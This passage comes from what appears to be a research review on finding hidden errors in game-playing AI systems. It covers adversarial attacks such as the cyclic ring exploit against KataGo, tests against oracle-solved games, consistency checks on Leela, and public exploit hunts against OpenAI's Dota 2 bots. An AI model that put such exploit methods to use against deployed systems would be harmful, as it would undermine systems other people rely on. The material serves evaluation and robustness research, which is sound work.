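A cleaner test would make the ring exploit worthless, as Wang and colleagues did with early passes, and train new adversaries from random weights. For instance, any game won through a captured ring could be scored as a loss for the adversary. If such adversaries failed after long training from many different starts, the case for rings as the main weakness would be much stronger. A search that rewards variety could look for other exploits without first blocking the known one.

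### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The hand-written positions have helped. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still calls the underlying problem unsolved, because some combination of a large enough ring and unusual surroundings will make the network misjudge the position. The interview was edited from a podcast, so his description may be somewhat older than March 2026.

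Changing the network's architecture may also help. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers and trained the network on a million games between strong human players. The cyclic adversary's measured chance of success was 24% against this network and 70% against a purely convolutional one trained on the same games, based on 24 games that Wang and colleagues supplied. But that adversary had learned to beat KataGo, not the new network. KataGo's own defence had also held off the same adversary, which began winning again after further training.

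KataGo switched to a transformer design for its strongest networks in 2026. *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but gives no results against adversaries. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and their own transformer program lost to the cyclic attack.

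## How many errors lie where strong play does not go?

Nobody can mark every move of a Go game as right or wrong, so the experiments on KataGo revealed a weakness only when an adversary won with it. In a solved game, an oracle can mark any move in any position, including positions that no match would reach. Researchers using oracles have found errors in anywhere from about one in 29,000 of the positions they tested to more than half. The rate depends on the game, how long the program trained, how much it searched before moving and how the researchers chose the positions.

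### Connect Four and Chomp

The programs that misplayed the first move of every game on rectangular Chomp boards came from a larger experiment, published in July 2026, in which Kong and colleagues trained several versions of AlphaZero. The standard version learned only from self-play. A history version, tried only in Chomp, took the last three positions as input instead of one, an idea Riis had proposed for Nim in 2024. Training for an oracle-taught version also penalised the network for giving low probability to the oracle's best moves. They trained each version three times, with 7,000 self-play games per run in Chomp and 14,000 in Connect Four.

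Each version then played 60 full games against itself and chose moves in positions the experimenters had reached by playing random legal moves. The table shows how often its choice was among the oracle's best moves. The last column gives a rough 95% confidence interval for the sampled positions, based only on the counts.

| Game | Version | Full games | Sampled positions | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
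| Connect Four | Standard | 78.5% of 2,165 | 33 of 56 (58.9%) | 46–71% |
| Connect Four | Oracle-taught | 84.9% of 2,153 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) | 64–86% |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Standard | 60.9% of 800 | 17 of 34 (50.0%) | 34–66% |
| Chomp, 9×10 | History | 48.3% of 563 | 6 of 34 (17.6%) | 8–34% |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Oracle-taught | 94.8% of 1,123 | 34 of 34 (100%) | 90–100% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Standard | 47.4% of 1,021 | 14 of 35 (40.0%) | 26–56% |
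| Chomp, 10×11 | History | 46.3% of 685 | 10 of 35 (28.6%) | 16–45% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Oracle-taught | 100% of 793 | 29 of 35 (82.9%) | 67–92% |

Agreement was higher in full games in seven of the eight rows, but most of the samples are too small to show much. For the standard Connect Four program, the drop of about 20 percentage points has an interval of roughly 7 to 33 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The drops for the history version on the smaller Chomp board and the oracle-taught version on the larger one are also clear. The standard program's drops of 11 and 7 points in Chomp could easily be due to chance. The one result in the other direction could be too, since a player that is right 94.8% of the time would get 34 positions in a row right about one time in six.

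These intervals also treat the moves as independent, although many come from the same game and each version had only three training runs. A larger sample would help. Chomp on a 9×10 board has only 92,378 positions, so testing thousands of them should be practical.

In Connect Four, a move that doesn't match the oracle's choice isn't always an error. The oracle ranks fast wins above slow ones and slow losses above fast ones, so a slower win counts as a mismatch. In one game that Kong and colleagues print in full, the standard program made 39 moves, of which 8 were mismatches and 5 changed the result under best play. The first player's opening move turned a win into a loss. Later errors changed the result under best play to a draw, back to a loss, to a draw again and finally to a win for the first player, who went on to win. The first player would also have won if both sides had played perfectly,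 so the final result doesn't reveal the five errors.

The oracle-taught program is the clearest example of errors that a perfect record can miss. On the 10×11 Chomp board it played 60 games without an error, yet it chose wrongly in 6 of the 35 sampled positions. In Chomp the oracle marks only moves from winning positions, and the second player never had one because the first player never erred. All 793 marked decisions in those games were therefore the first player's, and the games never tested whether the program could exploit an opponent's mistake.

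On square boards, a program can look perfect in tests that cover even less of the game. The first player can win by leaving only the top row and left column, then copying each of the opponent's bites on the other arm of the L. The standard program plays this way in the printed games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards. After that opening, a 9×9 game can reach only 81 of the board's 48,620 positions, all of them L-shaped, so the program's flawless moves there don't show how well it plays from the others.

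### Lost positions that became wins

Kong and colleagues also looked for positions in which the player to move would lose under best play but went on to win the game. This can happen only if the opponent later makes an error. In Connect Four, it happened in 117 of the standard program's 814 lost positions (14.4%) and 150 of the oracle-taught program's 863 (17.4%).

When a program wins from a lost position, the network learns from the final result and comes to rate that position as a win. The next round of search relies on this rating and may steer towards the same position. If both copies of the program share a blind spot, neither exploits the error, and the game results don't correct the label.

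However, the count is a poor guide to how many errors a program makes. On the 9×10 Chomp board, the figure was only 3.1% for the standard program but 14.0% for the far more accurate oracle-taught one. The timing of the errors probably explains this. The oracle-taught program erred in 26 of its 60 games, and its first error came after about 12 moves on average. By then the second player had faced about six lost positions, and if it went on to win, all six counted. Six positions in each of 26 games makes 156, close to the 149 observed. The standard program's first error came on the opening move, before the second player had faced any lost positions.

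### Nim and the difficulty of odd and even

Zhou and Riis found a similar gap in 2022, when they trained AlphaZero-type programs on Nim boards of three sizes. The smallest had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and the larger ones added heaps of 11 and 13. The table compares the programs' ratings with the accuracy of their networks.

| Heaps | Positions | Rating against earlier versions | Value network: who is winning? | Policy network: best move |
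|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | Rose quickly | About 90% correct | Much better than random |
| 6 | 46,080 | Rose more slowly | Just over 60% | Smaller advantage |
| 7 | 645,120 | Stalled after about 420 rounds | About 50%, like guessing | Almost the same as random |

The seven-heap program's rating rose for hundreds of training rounds, although its networks could barely distinguish won positions from lost ones. The program was improving relative to earlier versions of itself, which had the same problem.

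One example shows how close to normal play these failures can be. On the five-heap board, the first player wins by taking the whole heap of nine, and the trained network gives this opening a probability of 97.9%. Suppose an opponent moves first and makes the error of taking two counters from the heap of seven instead, leaving heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9.

A winning move in Nim leaves an even number of ones in every column when the heap sizes are written in binary. Here the two fives cancel out, and the winning move cuts the heap of nine to two. That leaves 1, 3 and 2, which are 01, 11 and 10 in binary, with two ones in each column. The network gave 97.4% of its probability to a losing move, taking eight counters instead of seven. Search didn't correct this error. Zhou and Riis's figures imply that the program tried the winning move once in its first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in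 more than four million.

A perfect opponent would never offer this chance, and the program would very rarely open this way in self-play. But the position is one move from the start, and an opponent that chose its first move at random would reach it in one game out of 25.

Zhou and Riis attribute the failures to parity, which is whether a string of binary digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Changing any one digit reverses the answer, so a network can't get it mostly right by recognising familiar patterns. Wrong labels from self-play make the rule harder to learn.

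Two further experiments tested this explanation. The first replaced the five-heap program's networks with tables that store a separate entry for every position. The table picked a correct move about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as the policy network. But it was no better than the value network at judging who was winning, even though that judgment depends on parity just as directly. In the second experiment, each player could take counters only from its own heaps, and the program learned to play correctly within ten rounds. This version removes much more than parity, since the best move is always to take one counter. Parity probably contributes to the failures, but these experiments don't show how much.

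The 2026 results in Chomp suggest that labels matter too. The history version was no better than the standard one on either board. Kong and colleagues point out that a Nim move changes one heap, while a bite in Chomp can remove a large block and affect many later moves, so a short history is less informative. The oracle-taught version used the same network design as the standard one but learned from correct answers, and it became far more accurate. In Chomp, at least, the network could represent much better play than it had learned from self-play.

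### Fifty thousand misjudged endgames

More training may not remove these programs' errors. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on 7.5 million games of Connect Four, hundreds of times as many as Kong and colleagues used. It learned to get optimal results from the normal start, but its value network still evaluated large numbers of positions incorrectly.

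Grupen and colleagues first studied tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to check every legal position. AlphaZero quickly learned to draw against an oracle, the best possible result. Its value network predicts results from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, so the squared error can be at most 4. But in about 4% of positions, the squared error was above 3. The errors were largest in positions that had come up rarely or never in training. When the researchers trained another program from random starting positions, errors this large almost disappeared.

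Connect Four has too many positions for such a check, so the trained program played 100,000 games against itself in which it was forced to choose the move its search rated lowest. These games produced 52,768 distinct endgame positions with a squared error above 1. The average squared error in these positions was 2.36, which is like rating a won position at −0.54. The same method found 10,241 such positions in tic-tac-toe on a four-by-four board. Three separately trained networks misjudged every one, so an unlucky training run can't be the cause.

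These figures count wrong evaluations by the network alone, whereas the Chomp and Connect Four percentages count moves that a program chose after searching. A program can misjudge a position and still play the right move. In some of the tic-tac-toe examples, the same network recommended a winning move while predicting a loss. The figure of 52,768 shows that many misjudged positions can exist alongside optimal results, but it is not an error rate because there is no total to compare it with.

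### Chess and Go endgames

Chess tablebases give the result of perfect play for only a small part of the game, but they allow very large tests within it. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero on nearly 20.7 million endgame positions with three or four pieces, covering all the nontrivial types. A network from near the start of training chose a move that worsened the result in about 10% of the positions. A much stronger network, the best of its series up to May 2021, made 47,586 such errors, or 0.2%. With 400 visits of search per move, it made 714, or one in about 29,000 positions.

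This is far better than the results in Chomp, even though nobody chose the positions to resemble Leela's own games. The remaining errors may have a similar cause. With a queen against a rook, only 3.4% of positions are draws, and the strong network without search erred in 2% of these, compared with 0.15% of the wins. It also made more errors at distances from mate that are rare in the tablebase. But positions that are rare in the tablebase aren't necessarily rare in training, and Haque and colleagues left checking the training games for later work.

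More pieces make the task harder. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) added a sample of five-piece positions. With a bishop and knight against a pawn, Leela's network without search erred in 3.4% of won positions and 3.6% of drawn ones. The tests in both years used modest searches, so they show how thoroughly the networks had learned these endgames, not how well Leela plays at full strength.

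Go has no tablebase, but an exact solver can handle endgames in which safe stones divide the board into separate small areas. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used such a solver to test KataGo with 100 visits per move. KataGo chose a correct move in 98.3% of 126 positions from perfectly played endgames, but in only 73.6% of 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go. It then played against the solver from won positions and kept the win in 90.8% of one set of matches. The strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell as the search limit increased towards 102,400 visits.

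A program's reputation can also be misleading. In 2002, Romein and Bal solved Awari, a game of sowing and capturing seeds. Husna and Müller recall that two leading programs, which people had thought almost perfect, turned out to play a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

### Forced mates that Leela missed

Outside the tablebases, a forced mate can also act as an oracle, because anyone can check it once it is known. In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) gave Leela a corrected version of Plaskett's puzzle, a composed position in which White can force mate in 15 moves. The solution includes a sacrifice that looks terrible until one sees the mate. Leela examined 60 million positions without finding the mate and spent 92.5% of that effort on a different first move. When Maharaj and colleagues played the correct first move for it, Leela found the mate after 5.5 million positions.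 Stockfish 14, which searches far more positions per second, found the mate from the original position in about 24 minutes on an ordinary processor.

Zhou and Riis describe a simpler failure from an actual game between Leela and Stockfish 12. Leela missed a forced mate in five moves even after examining more than a million positions. Both examples involve versions of Leela from about 2021, and later versions may well solve them. The two examples show that a blind spot can persist despite long training and heavy search, but they can't show how common such blind spots are.

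### Contradictions that need no oracle

A program's evaluations may contradict each other even where nobody knows the right evaluation. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, compared pairs of chess positions that should have the same value. For example, rotating a board without pawns or castling rights should not change the value, and neither should playing the only legal move. They gave Leela 400 visits per position and measured how much its evaluations differed within each pair, on a scale from −1 to 1.

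| Change to the position | Positions tested | Evaluation changed by more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 generated at random | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play Leela's recommended move | 400,000 from a game database | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 from a game database | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchange the two sides' positions | 400,000 from a game database | 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

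If two evaluations disagree, at least one is wrong, but the check doesn't show which. Eight times as much search reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions with the largest contradictions and keeps the best results. It found up to nine times as many severe contradictions as random sampling, but fewer mild ones.

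The method can't find errors that a program makes consistently. For example, a network that rated every chess position as a draw would pass all four checks. Fluri and colleagues warn that a model that passes simple checks may still have faults, so the contradiction rate is only a lower bound on the error rate, much as an adversary's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

### Do errors matter if they never arise?

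A developer might object that these errors are harmless because serious games never reach such positions, and results with search partly support this. In the four-piece chess endgames, searching with 400 visits removed more than 98% of the strong network's errors, so most of them would never have affected the move played. Some of the remaining errors don't affect results either. KataGo failed to solve one Go endgame with any amount of search that Husna and Müller tried, but this never changed the result of a match because the side to move was already losing.

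But some errors arise in serious games. Leela missed its mate in five while playing Stockfish. Fluri and colleagues found one contradiction in a position from a master-level game, where Leela recommended a rook move that allowed a mating attack. After that move, its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0. In roughly 120 of the 400,000 sampled database positions, playing Leela's recommended move changed its evaluation by more than 0.5.

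A misjudged position can also affect a game without ever appearing in it. A program that searches chooses its move partly by evaluating thousands of positions it will never reach. Haque and colleagues show an endgame in which Leela's policy network ranked the winning pawn move first. With searches of up to 1,600 visits, Leela switched to a king move that only drew, because its value network overrated the position after that move. It chose the winning move only after about 2,700 visits. A tester who recorded the positions on the board would see the bad king move but not the misjudged position that caused it.

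### Which positions should count?

Any error rate depends on which positions the tester includes and how much weight each one gets. Let $\mu(s)$ be the share of the test given to position $s$, and $e(s)$ the probability that the policy makes an error there. The measured error rate is

$$E=\sum_s \mu(s)\,e(s)$$

In a match, the two players' habits determine $\mu$. When a tester picks the positions, the same policy can get very different scores depending on which ones are picked. KataGo's error rate with 100 visits was 1.7% on the positions from perfectly played endgames and 26.4% on the book problems, and neither figure is its true error rate in Go. The endgame set gives more weight to easy positions, where several moves are correct and little remains to be decided, while the book problems were chosen because they are difficult.

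Giving every legal position the same weight fills the test with positions that nobody would play into or find difficult. Many of the 20.7 million chess positions are probably easy wins, so an error rate of one in 29,000 may make Leela look better than it would in the endgames that players struggle with. Kong and colleagues instead generated positions with random legal moves, which often produce positions that require absurd play by both sides and favour positions that many sequences of moves can reach.

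Sampled positions may also be harder for reasons other than unfamiliarity. Anderson and colleagues counted the legal moves in each chess endgame and how many of them were errors. Human players generally erred more often when more of the available moves were errors. Many positions allowed only one error, and many others only one correct move. If random play in Connect Four tends to produce positions with fewer correct moves, some of the standard program's drop from 78.5% to 58.9% would have happened even in familiar positions. Comparing full-game and sampled positions with the same number of legal and correct moves would help separate the effects of difficulty and unfamiliarity.

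It would also help to record the fewest opponent errors needed to reach each position while the tested policy makes its usual moves. The Nim position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 can be reached after only one error, so it is more urgent than a position that takes ten.

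## Do weaker or erring opponents find what strong ones miss?

A position one opponent error away from normal play should be easy to reach by testing against an opponent that makes errors. In *Toward an Ideal Trainer*, Epstein (1994) studied how a program's training opponent affects its later play, and tested the trained program against opponents that erred at different rates.

### Hoyle and its four challengers

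Epstein's program, Hoyle, learned two-player board games with no hidden information. Epstein used three draw games, which end in a draw if neither side makes an error.

In a game that is drawn under perfect play, a perfect opponent never makes a losing move, so every match stays within the small share of lines in which that side makes no error. A program that trains only against this opponent therefore sees few of the positions that arise against ordinary opponents.

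Tic-tac-toe shows how few positions arise under perfect play. A first move and a reply can be combined in 72 ways, and only 24 of them keep the draw. The only safe reply to a corner opening is the centre. If a program always opens in a corner, a perfect opponent always takes the centre, so the program never faces the seven other replies, any of which would let it force a win.

Epstein compared several ways of training Hoyle. In some, Hoyle learned from a perfect player or from one that sometimes erred, and in others it directed its own training. Lesson-and-practice training combined an expert's guidance with practice that Hoyle directed using what it already knew.

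Hoyle then faced a perfect player and three other challengers that chose 10%, 70% and 100% of their moves at random. These random moves work much like the trembles that game theorists use to give every position a small chance of being reached.

She scored the games with two measures. Reliability is how well a program avoids losing, and power is how well it wins when its opponent errs. Against a perfect player, power is always 0%, because that player never errs.

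The next table gives the corresponding odds in tic-tac-toe when the program opens in a corner. These odds follow from the game's rules and the noise rates, and are not Epstein's results.

| Challenger | First reply gives the program a winning position | Next three moves all come from the perfect player |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 100% |
| 10% random | 8.75% | 72.9% |
| 70% random | 61.25% | 2.7% |
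| Random | 87.5% | 0% |

Epstein found that repeatedly leading the program Hoyle along the same high-quality lines of play prepared it too narrowly for the variety it would meet later. Random choice added variety but was unreliable, presumably because luck decided which positions came up. When Hoyle directed its own training, it could overlook important situations. Lesson and practice training was particularly effective, and Epstein recommended training with play at many levels.

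Those findings are about training. For testing, the study mainly shows that a perfect challenger can measure reliability but not power. It did not test which challenger would expose the most errors in one fixed program. But its result on random choice suggests a problem for noisy test opponents, since the positions they reach would also depend on luck.

Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, reports a similar effect in a four-player card game. One program trained only against a fixed set of rules called Smart, and then won 37.8% of its games against three copies of Smart. Another trained by self-play and won 43.5% against the same opponents. Patwa attributes the difference to Smart always making the same choice in the same situation, so that games against it keep reaching the same narrow range of positions. Each figure comes from a single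 training run.

### How often should a test opponent err?

An opponent that exposes a fault by winning has to do two things. It must bring about the position, then play well enough to make the fault count. Suppose this takes one error at a particular move, followed by $k$ correct moves. If the opponent errs on each move with probability $p$, the chance of both is

$$p(1-p)^k$$

The opponent must make an error and then follow it up correctly, so it cannot succeed if it never errs or errs on every move. Its chance of success is highest when its error rate is $p=1/(k+1)$. For $k=9$, this rate is 10%, and the opponent succeeds in about one game in 26. At an error rate of 70%, it succeeds in about one game in 73,000.

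Missed chances to exploit an opponent's errors are harder to see in the results. If the opponent errs only once, a policy that misses the chance to win usually draws or loses. If the opponent keeps erring, the policy gets another chance every few moves and will probably win eventually. The tester then sees a win but not how many chances the policy missed first.

If an oracle marks the moves, the opponent only has to bring about varied positions, and a very erratic one may do that well.

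### Recent tests at several levels of strength

Language models playing chess provide the clearest recent example of a weakness that tests against a strong opponent would probably miss. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, had more than 50 models play 30 games each against a player that chose legal moves at random. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o won only 3.3% of its games, lost 6.7% and drew the other 90%. Its games lasted an average of 195 half-moves, close to the limit of 200, so the model probably survived without knowing how to finish. A full-strength engine would presumably have beaten it every time, and those losses would not have shown whether it could win from a winning position.

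Games against the random player revealed little about the better models. OpenAI's o3 won every game at its medium reasoning setting and 90% at its low one. Kolasani and colleagues therefore tested o3 at the low setting against an engine with adjustable strength and estimated the model's rating at 758, far below master level.

Tests against random opponents also failed to distinguish between programs for the card game Gin Rummy. In *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026) trained programs that beat a random player more than 99% of the time. A rule-based expert that the programs had never trained against beat each of them in 70 to 99% of games. Better training methods raised the best program's win rate against the expert from about 30% to 34%, an improvement that would hardly show against a random player.

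The same pattern appears in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026), which ranks its test opponents by strength. Four simple programs that attack early ranked in the weaker half, so perfect scores against them are not very informative. The two methods being compared differed only against opponents from the middle and upper tiers.

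One opponent in that study, a neural network, ranked near the top on the map it had trained on. On two maps with the bases in other places, it lost every game, even to a program that moved largely at random. The change of map, rather than the weak opponent's play, had put the network in an unfamiliar situation.

A much weaker opponent may find no flaws when games start from the normal position. In *Minibal* (2026), Cohen-Solal and Cazenave matched programs with strong neural networks against programs with weaker ones in seven board games. The strong side lost 2.1% of 5,600 games. Against a basic Monte Carlo tree search with no network, its average result was 100%.

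Cohen-Solal and Cazenave also built an opponent that looks for the smallest win it can get, or the narrowest loss if it sees no win. Against the weaker programs, it drew 54% of its games and split the rest about evenly between wins and losses. They designed it to make games more enjoyable for people, but it might also be a good test of power, since it gives up large advantages while still playing competently.

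*PillagerBench* (2025) describes a language-model agent for team contests in Minecraft. In one contest, after 20 rounds of play against an identical copy, the agent went from averaging 3 points ahead of simple built-in opponents to 5.2 points behind them. It had adapted to its own strategies, and games against the simple opponents revealed this. In another contest, where the opponent's strategy mattered less, self-play improved its results.

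In *VGC-Bench* (2025), stronger human players did better against the best program. It won all five matches against an intermediate Pokémon player but only two of five against an advanced one. It also won matches against an expert who had qualified for the world championships, but strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row.

Most of these results favour testing against strong opponents, at least for comparing policies that can already beat weak ones. None of the studies compares how many different errors each opponent exposes, and that number can't be determined from win rates.

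### The one-on-one Dota 2 bot

People can depart from normal play more deliberately than a program with random noise can. In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five each defend a base, and each player controls a character called a hero. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy base, and defensive towers stand in their way. Some tournaments also include a one-on-one version.

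In August 2017, OpenAI tested a bot for one-on-one Dota 2 against top players. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced that the bot had gone undefeated against many of them that week, but OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that six current or former professionals played 30 games and won three. Sumail, the top one-on-one player, lost 6–0 and called the bot unbeatable, then won two of three games against the previous day's version.

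The third win came from Pajkatt, who bought a magic wand unusually early, lured the bot into a fight and used the wand to heal himself. During training, the bot had used only a few dozen approved sets of items, and it had never played against an early wand. OpenAI added the wand to the approved list. Two days after Pajkatt's win, its staff noticed that a newer version of the bot was losing a lot of health early to tempt its opponent to attack. That version fell for the same trick when copies of it played each other, and further self-play taught the bot to counter it.

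OpenAI then let visitors at the championship play more than 1,000 games and try to beat the bot by any means possible. They found three kinds of exploit:

- **Pulling creeps.** The player got the bot's creeps to give chase as soon as they appeared and led dozens of them around the map. The bot's tower eventually fell. This seems to have needed little fighting skill once a player knew the trick.
- **Buying speed.** Two items, Orb of Venom and Wind Lace, made the player much faster than the bot at the start and allowed a quick first kill. The purchase itself took no skill, but the player still had to use the head start to kill the bot once more.
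- **Killing the bot at the start.** The player had to hit it with three to five short-range blasts in quick succession. OpenAI says this needed a lot of skill, and the players who managed it had ratings of 6,000 to 7,000.

For comparison, 58% of players had ratings below 3,000 and only one in 10,000 was above 7,500. An odd attempt to distract the bot with a rush of couriers (the units that carry items) did not work. Dot Esports reported that by the end of the day, non-professional players had won all 50 prizes for beating the bot.

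### The public against OpenAI Five

OpenAI later built OpenAI Five for the full game, with a copy of one neural network controlling each of the five heroes. On April 13, 2019, it beat the world champions, OG, in both games of a match. OpenAI (2019) then invited the public to help find out how exploitable it was, noting that clever strategies had beaten the one-on-one bot.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five in the trial from April 18 to 21. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%, and 29 teams won the other 42. People often gave up early, some of them right after choosing heroes, and those games counted as wins for the program. Without the 3,140 abandoned games, its win rate was 99.0%.

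A high average win rate can hide a strategy that beats the policy nearly every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that one team won ten games. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reported that those wins came in a row and followed one consistent plan. The players spread out to attack buildings, avoided large fights and stopped the bot's creeps before they reached the base. They also used invisibility to escape and bought items for destroying buildings quickly. If every game had carried the average 0.6% chance of a human win, ten wins in a row would have been practically impossible.

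The 115 people who beat OpenAI Five were strong players, though. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives their average rating as 6,500, when 5,000 was roughly the 95th percentile. The first human win came after 459 games, and ONE Esports names the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand.

OpenAI's Greg Brockman told GamesBeat that players had worked together to catalogue every weakness in OpenAI Five but found no "easy-to-execute exploits" of the kind that affect human-programmed bots. His statement fits the record better than the claim that OpenAI Five had no exploitable weakness, because the plan that won ten games was repeatable but required a coordinated team.

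### What the public did differently

The public found weaknesses that the best players had not shown, but the tests differed in more than the strength of the opponents.

| Test | Games | Wins for people |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals against the one-on-one bot | 30 | 3 |
| Visitors against the one-on-one bot | Over 1,000 | At least 50, if each prize required a separate win |
| OG against OpenAI Five | 2 | 0 |
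| Public against OpenAI Five | 7,257 | 42 |

The number of games alone explains a good deal. An exploit that appears in one game in a hundred has a 74% chance of never appearing in 30 games, but it will almost certainly appear in 1,000. The 30 professional games also involved several versions of the bot, and the version that faced Dendi, the last professional, played him only twice. OG's two losses would be unsurprising even if OG had a 50% chance of winning each game.

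The figures also don't show that visitors won more often than professionals. Professionals won 10% of their games, whereas 50 visitor wins in just over 1,000 games would be about 5%. The visitors may well have won more than 50, since the prizes set only a minimum. The visitors' most distinctive contribution was the variety of their methods.

Freedom to choose a strategy probably mattered more than lack of skill. Pajkatt was a professional, yet he found a weakness by buying an item the bot had never faced. The set-up of a match can also matter a lot. In 2018, OpenAI Five won its first two games against a team of very strong players, then lost the third after the audience picked deliberately bad heroes for it (OpenAI, 2018). Before that game began, the program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%. The loss doesn't prove that it played badly, because the heroes may have left it with little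 chance.

WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* says that OG also tried to exploit the bots' weaknesses and still lost, so intent alone isn't enough. But OG played only two games, which left little time to try an idea, see it fail and improve it. The public had four days and shared its discoveries on Reddit and Discord, so later players could build on what earlier ones had learned. This made the public trial much more like a joint search for exploits than a random sample of games.

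The difference between the two programs' results is harder to explain. OpenAI Five had about 100 times as much training compute as the one-on-one bot. OpenAI also varied the heroes and their items at random during training, to prepare it for a wide range of strategies. This resembles Epstein's advice, but the game had also changed. OpenAI had already said that the tricks used against the one-on-one bot would not count as exploits in the five-player game.

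Some of OpenAI Five's faults may also come from outside its learned policy. Hand-written rules controlled the order in which heroes bought items and which items they kept in reserve. According to ONE Esports, Brockman called these scripted parts a clear weakness that further training wouldn't fix. He said the program could still learn to deal with invisibility, however.

### Why random moves seldom make a plan

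A player making random moves would have been unlikely to find any of the public's successful plans. OpenAI Five acts 7.5 times per second and chooses from at least 8,000 actions each time, so even a one-minute plan takes 450 decisions that all have to serve the same purpose. Random decisions tend to cancel out. If a hero takes 450 steps in random directions, it typically ends up only about 21 steps from where it started. GamesBeat describes the untrained heroes in OpenAI's project as walking aimlessly around the map.

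Adding noise to a good player doesn't help much either. If the player chooses each action at random with probability 10%, its normal policy will usually choose the next action after a strange one and return to ordinary play. The chance that a run of ten random actions starts at any given moment is one in ten billion. With about 20,000 actions per game, one such run would occur roughly every 500,000 games and last 1.3 seconds. More noise makes the runs longer, but the actions in them are still uncoordinated.

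In tic-tac-toe, a single wrong reply can lead to positions that never arise in perfect play, so adding noise to each of the opponent's moves is enough to reach them. To find something like creep pulling in Dota 2, a test opponent would need to commit to one odd choice for the whole game, such as an unusual set of items or a refusal to fight, and have enough skill to carry out the plan. The cyclic adversary used against KataGo does this. It loses to amateurs but builds its trap consistently over dozens of moves.

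## What is gained by choosing where the test starts?

Testers can set up a position themselves and start play there, rather than wait for an opponent to bring it about. This is the only way to observe an unchanged policy in situations it avoids, such as region D of the four-region game.

Choosing where the test starts also saves time when a situation is merely rare. If a poker situation normally comes up in one hand in a thousand, a tester who deals it directly can test it in every hand. But the tester then has to decide which cards the opponent probably holds, because that depends on how the hand reached that situation.

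### Random moves and archives

The simplest way to get unusual starts is to play random legal moves. The notes on the *train data* for Egaroucid, an Othello program, describe games that open with a random number of random moves and continue with normal play. The published data leave out positions from before the random moves ended, because a bad random move can make the final score a poor guide to the earlier position's value. Random play also produced the positions in which Kong and colleagues' standard Connect Four program did much worse than in full games, though such positions often look nothing like those in real games.

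Saved positions from a program's own games are closer to normal play. Trudeau and Bowling (2023) used them to train a program called Go-Exploit in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*. AlphaZero begins every training game from the normal start and samples its moves at random only in the opening, so it sees less variety later in each game. Go-Exploit starts some games normally and the rest from a randomly chosen saved position.

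Trudeau and Bowling tried two kinds of archive, one of positions that had appeared on the board and one of positions that the program had searched, including those on lines it did not play. The second kind is probably more useful to a tester because it contains positions that the policy avoids but that are only a few moves from its usual games, and the program's evaluations of them affect which moves it plays.

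After 600 training steps in Connect Four, four versions of Go-Exploit scored 59 to 64% against AlphaZero. After 900 steps in 9×9 Go, they scored 64 to 67%. They had also visited more distinct positions deep in the game than AlphaZero. In Connect Four positions examined during search, their value networks' squared error averaged 0.108 to 0.136, compared with 0.161 for AlphaZero. But this error measures the difference between the network's prediction and the result of the program's own play, so it would not detect a mistake that both sides make in self-play.

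Varied starts may not account for all of Go-Exploit's improvement. Games that begin partway through are shorter, so Go-Exploit finished about twice as many per training step and had more results to learn from. KataGo varies starts differently, by sampling the first few moves from its policy network and occasionally branching off to a different move. When Trudeau and Bowling added this method to AlphaZero in Connect Four, it helped only slightly.

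An archive can only contain positions the program or its search has already reached. For example, KataGo's self-play rarely produced large rings, so its developers had to write the ring positions by hand.

### Two extra stones on a Go board

Testers can also slightly change a position from a real game. Lan, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), adding either a single stone or one stone of each colour to positions from recorded Go games. They put the stones in territory that one player already controlled, where they should change neither the best move nor who is winning.

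Lan and colleagues used a strong version of KataGo, making 800 visits per move, as an examiner to check that adding stones had not changed a position's value much. The examiner's estimated win rate had to stay within 10 percentage points of the original. When they added two stones, each also had to be worth no more than a pass, within the same margin. The added stones might mislead the examiner too, so they made it consider the move it had rated best in the original position.

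The tested program then had to choose a good move in the original position and a bad one in the changed position. A bad move was one that shifted the estimated win rate by at least 50 points. The program's move in the original position also had to remain good after the change, and its move in the changed position had to be bad even before the change. This ensured that a better move was available and that the program had just found it in the original position.

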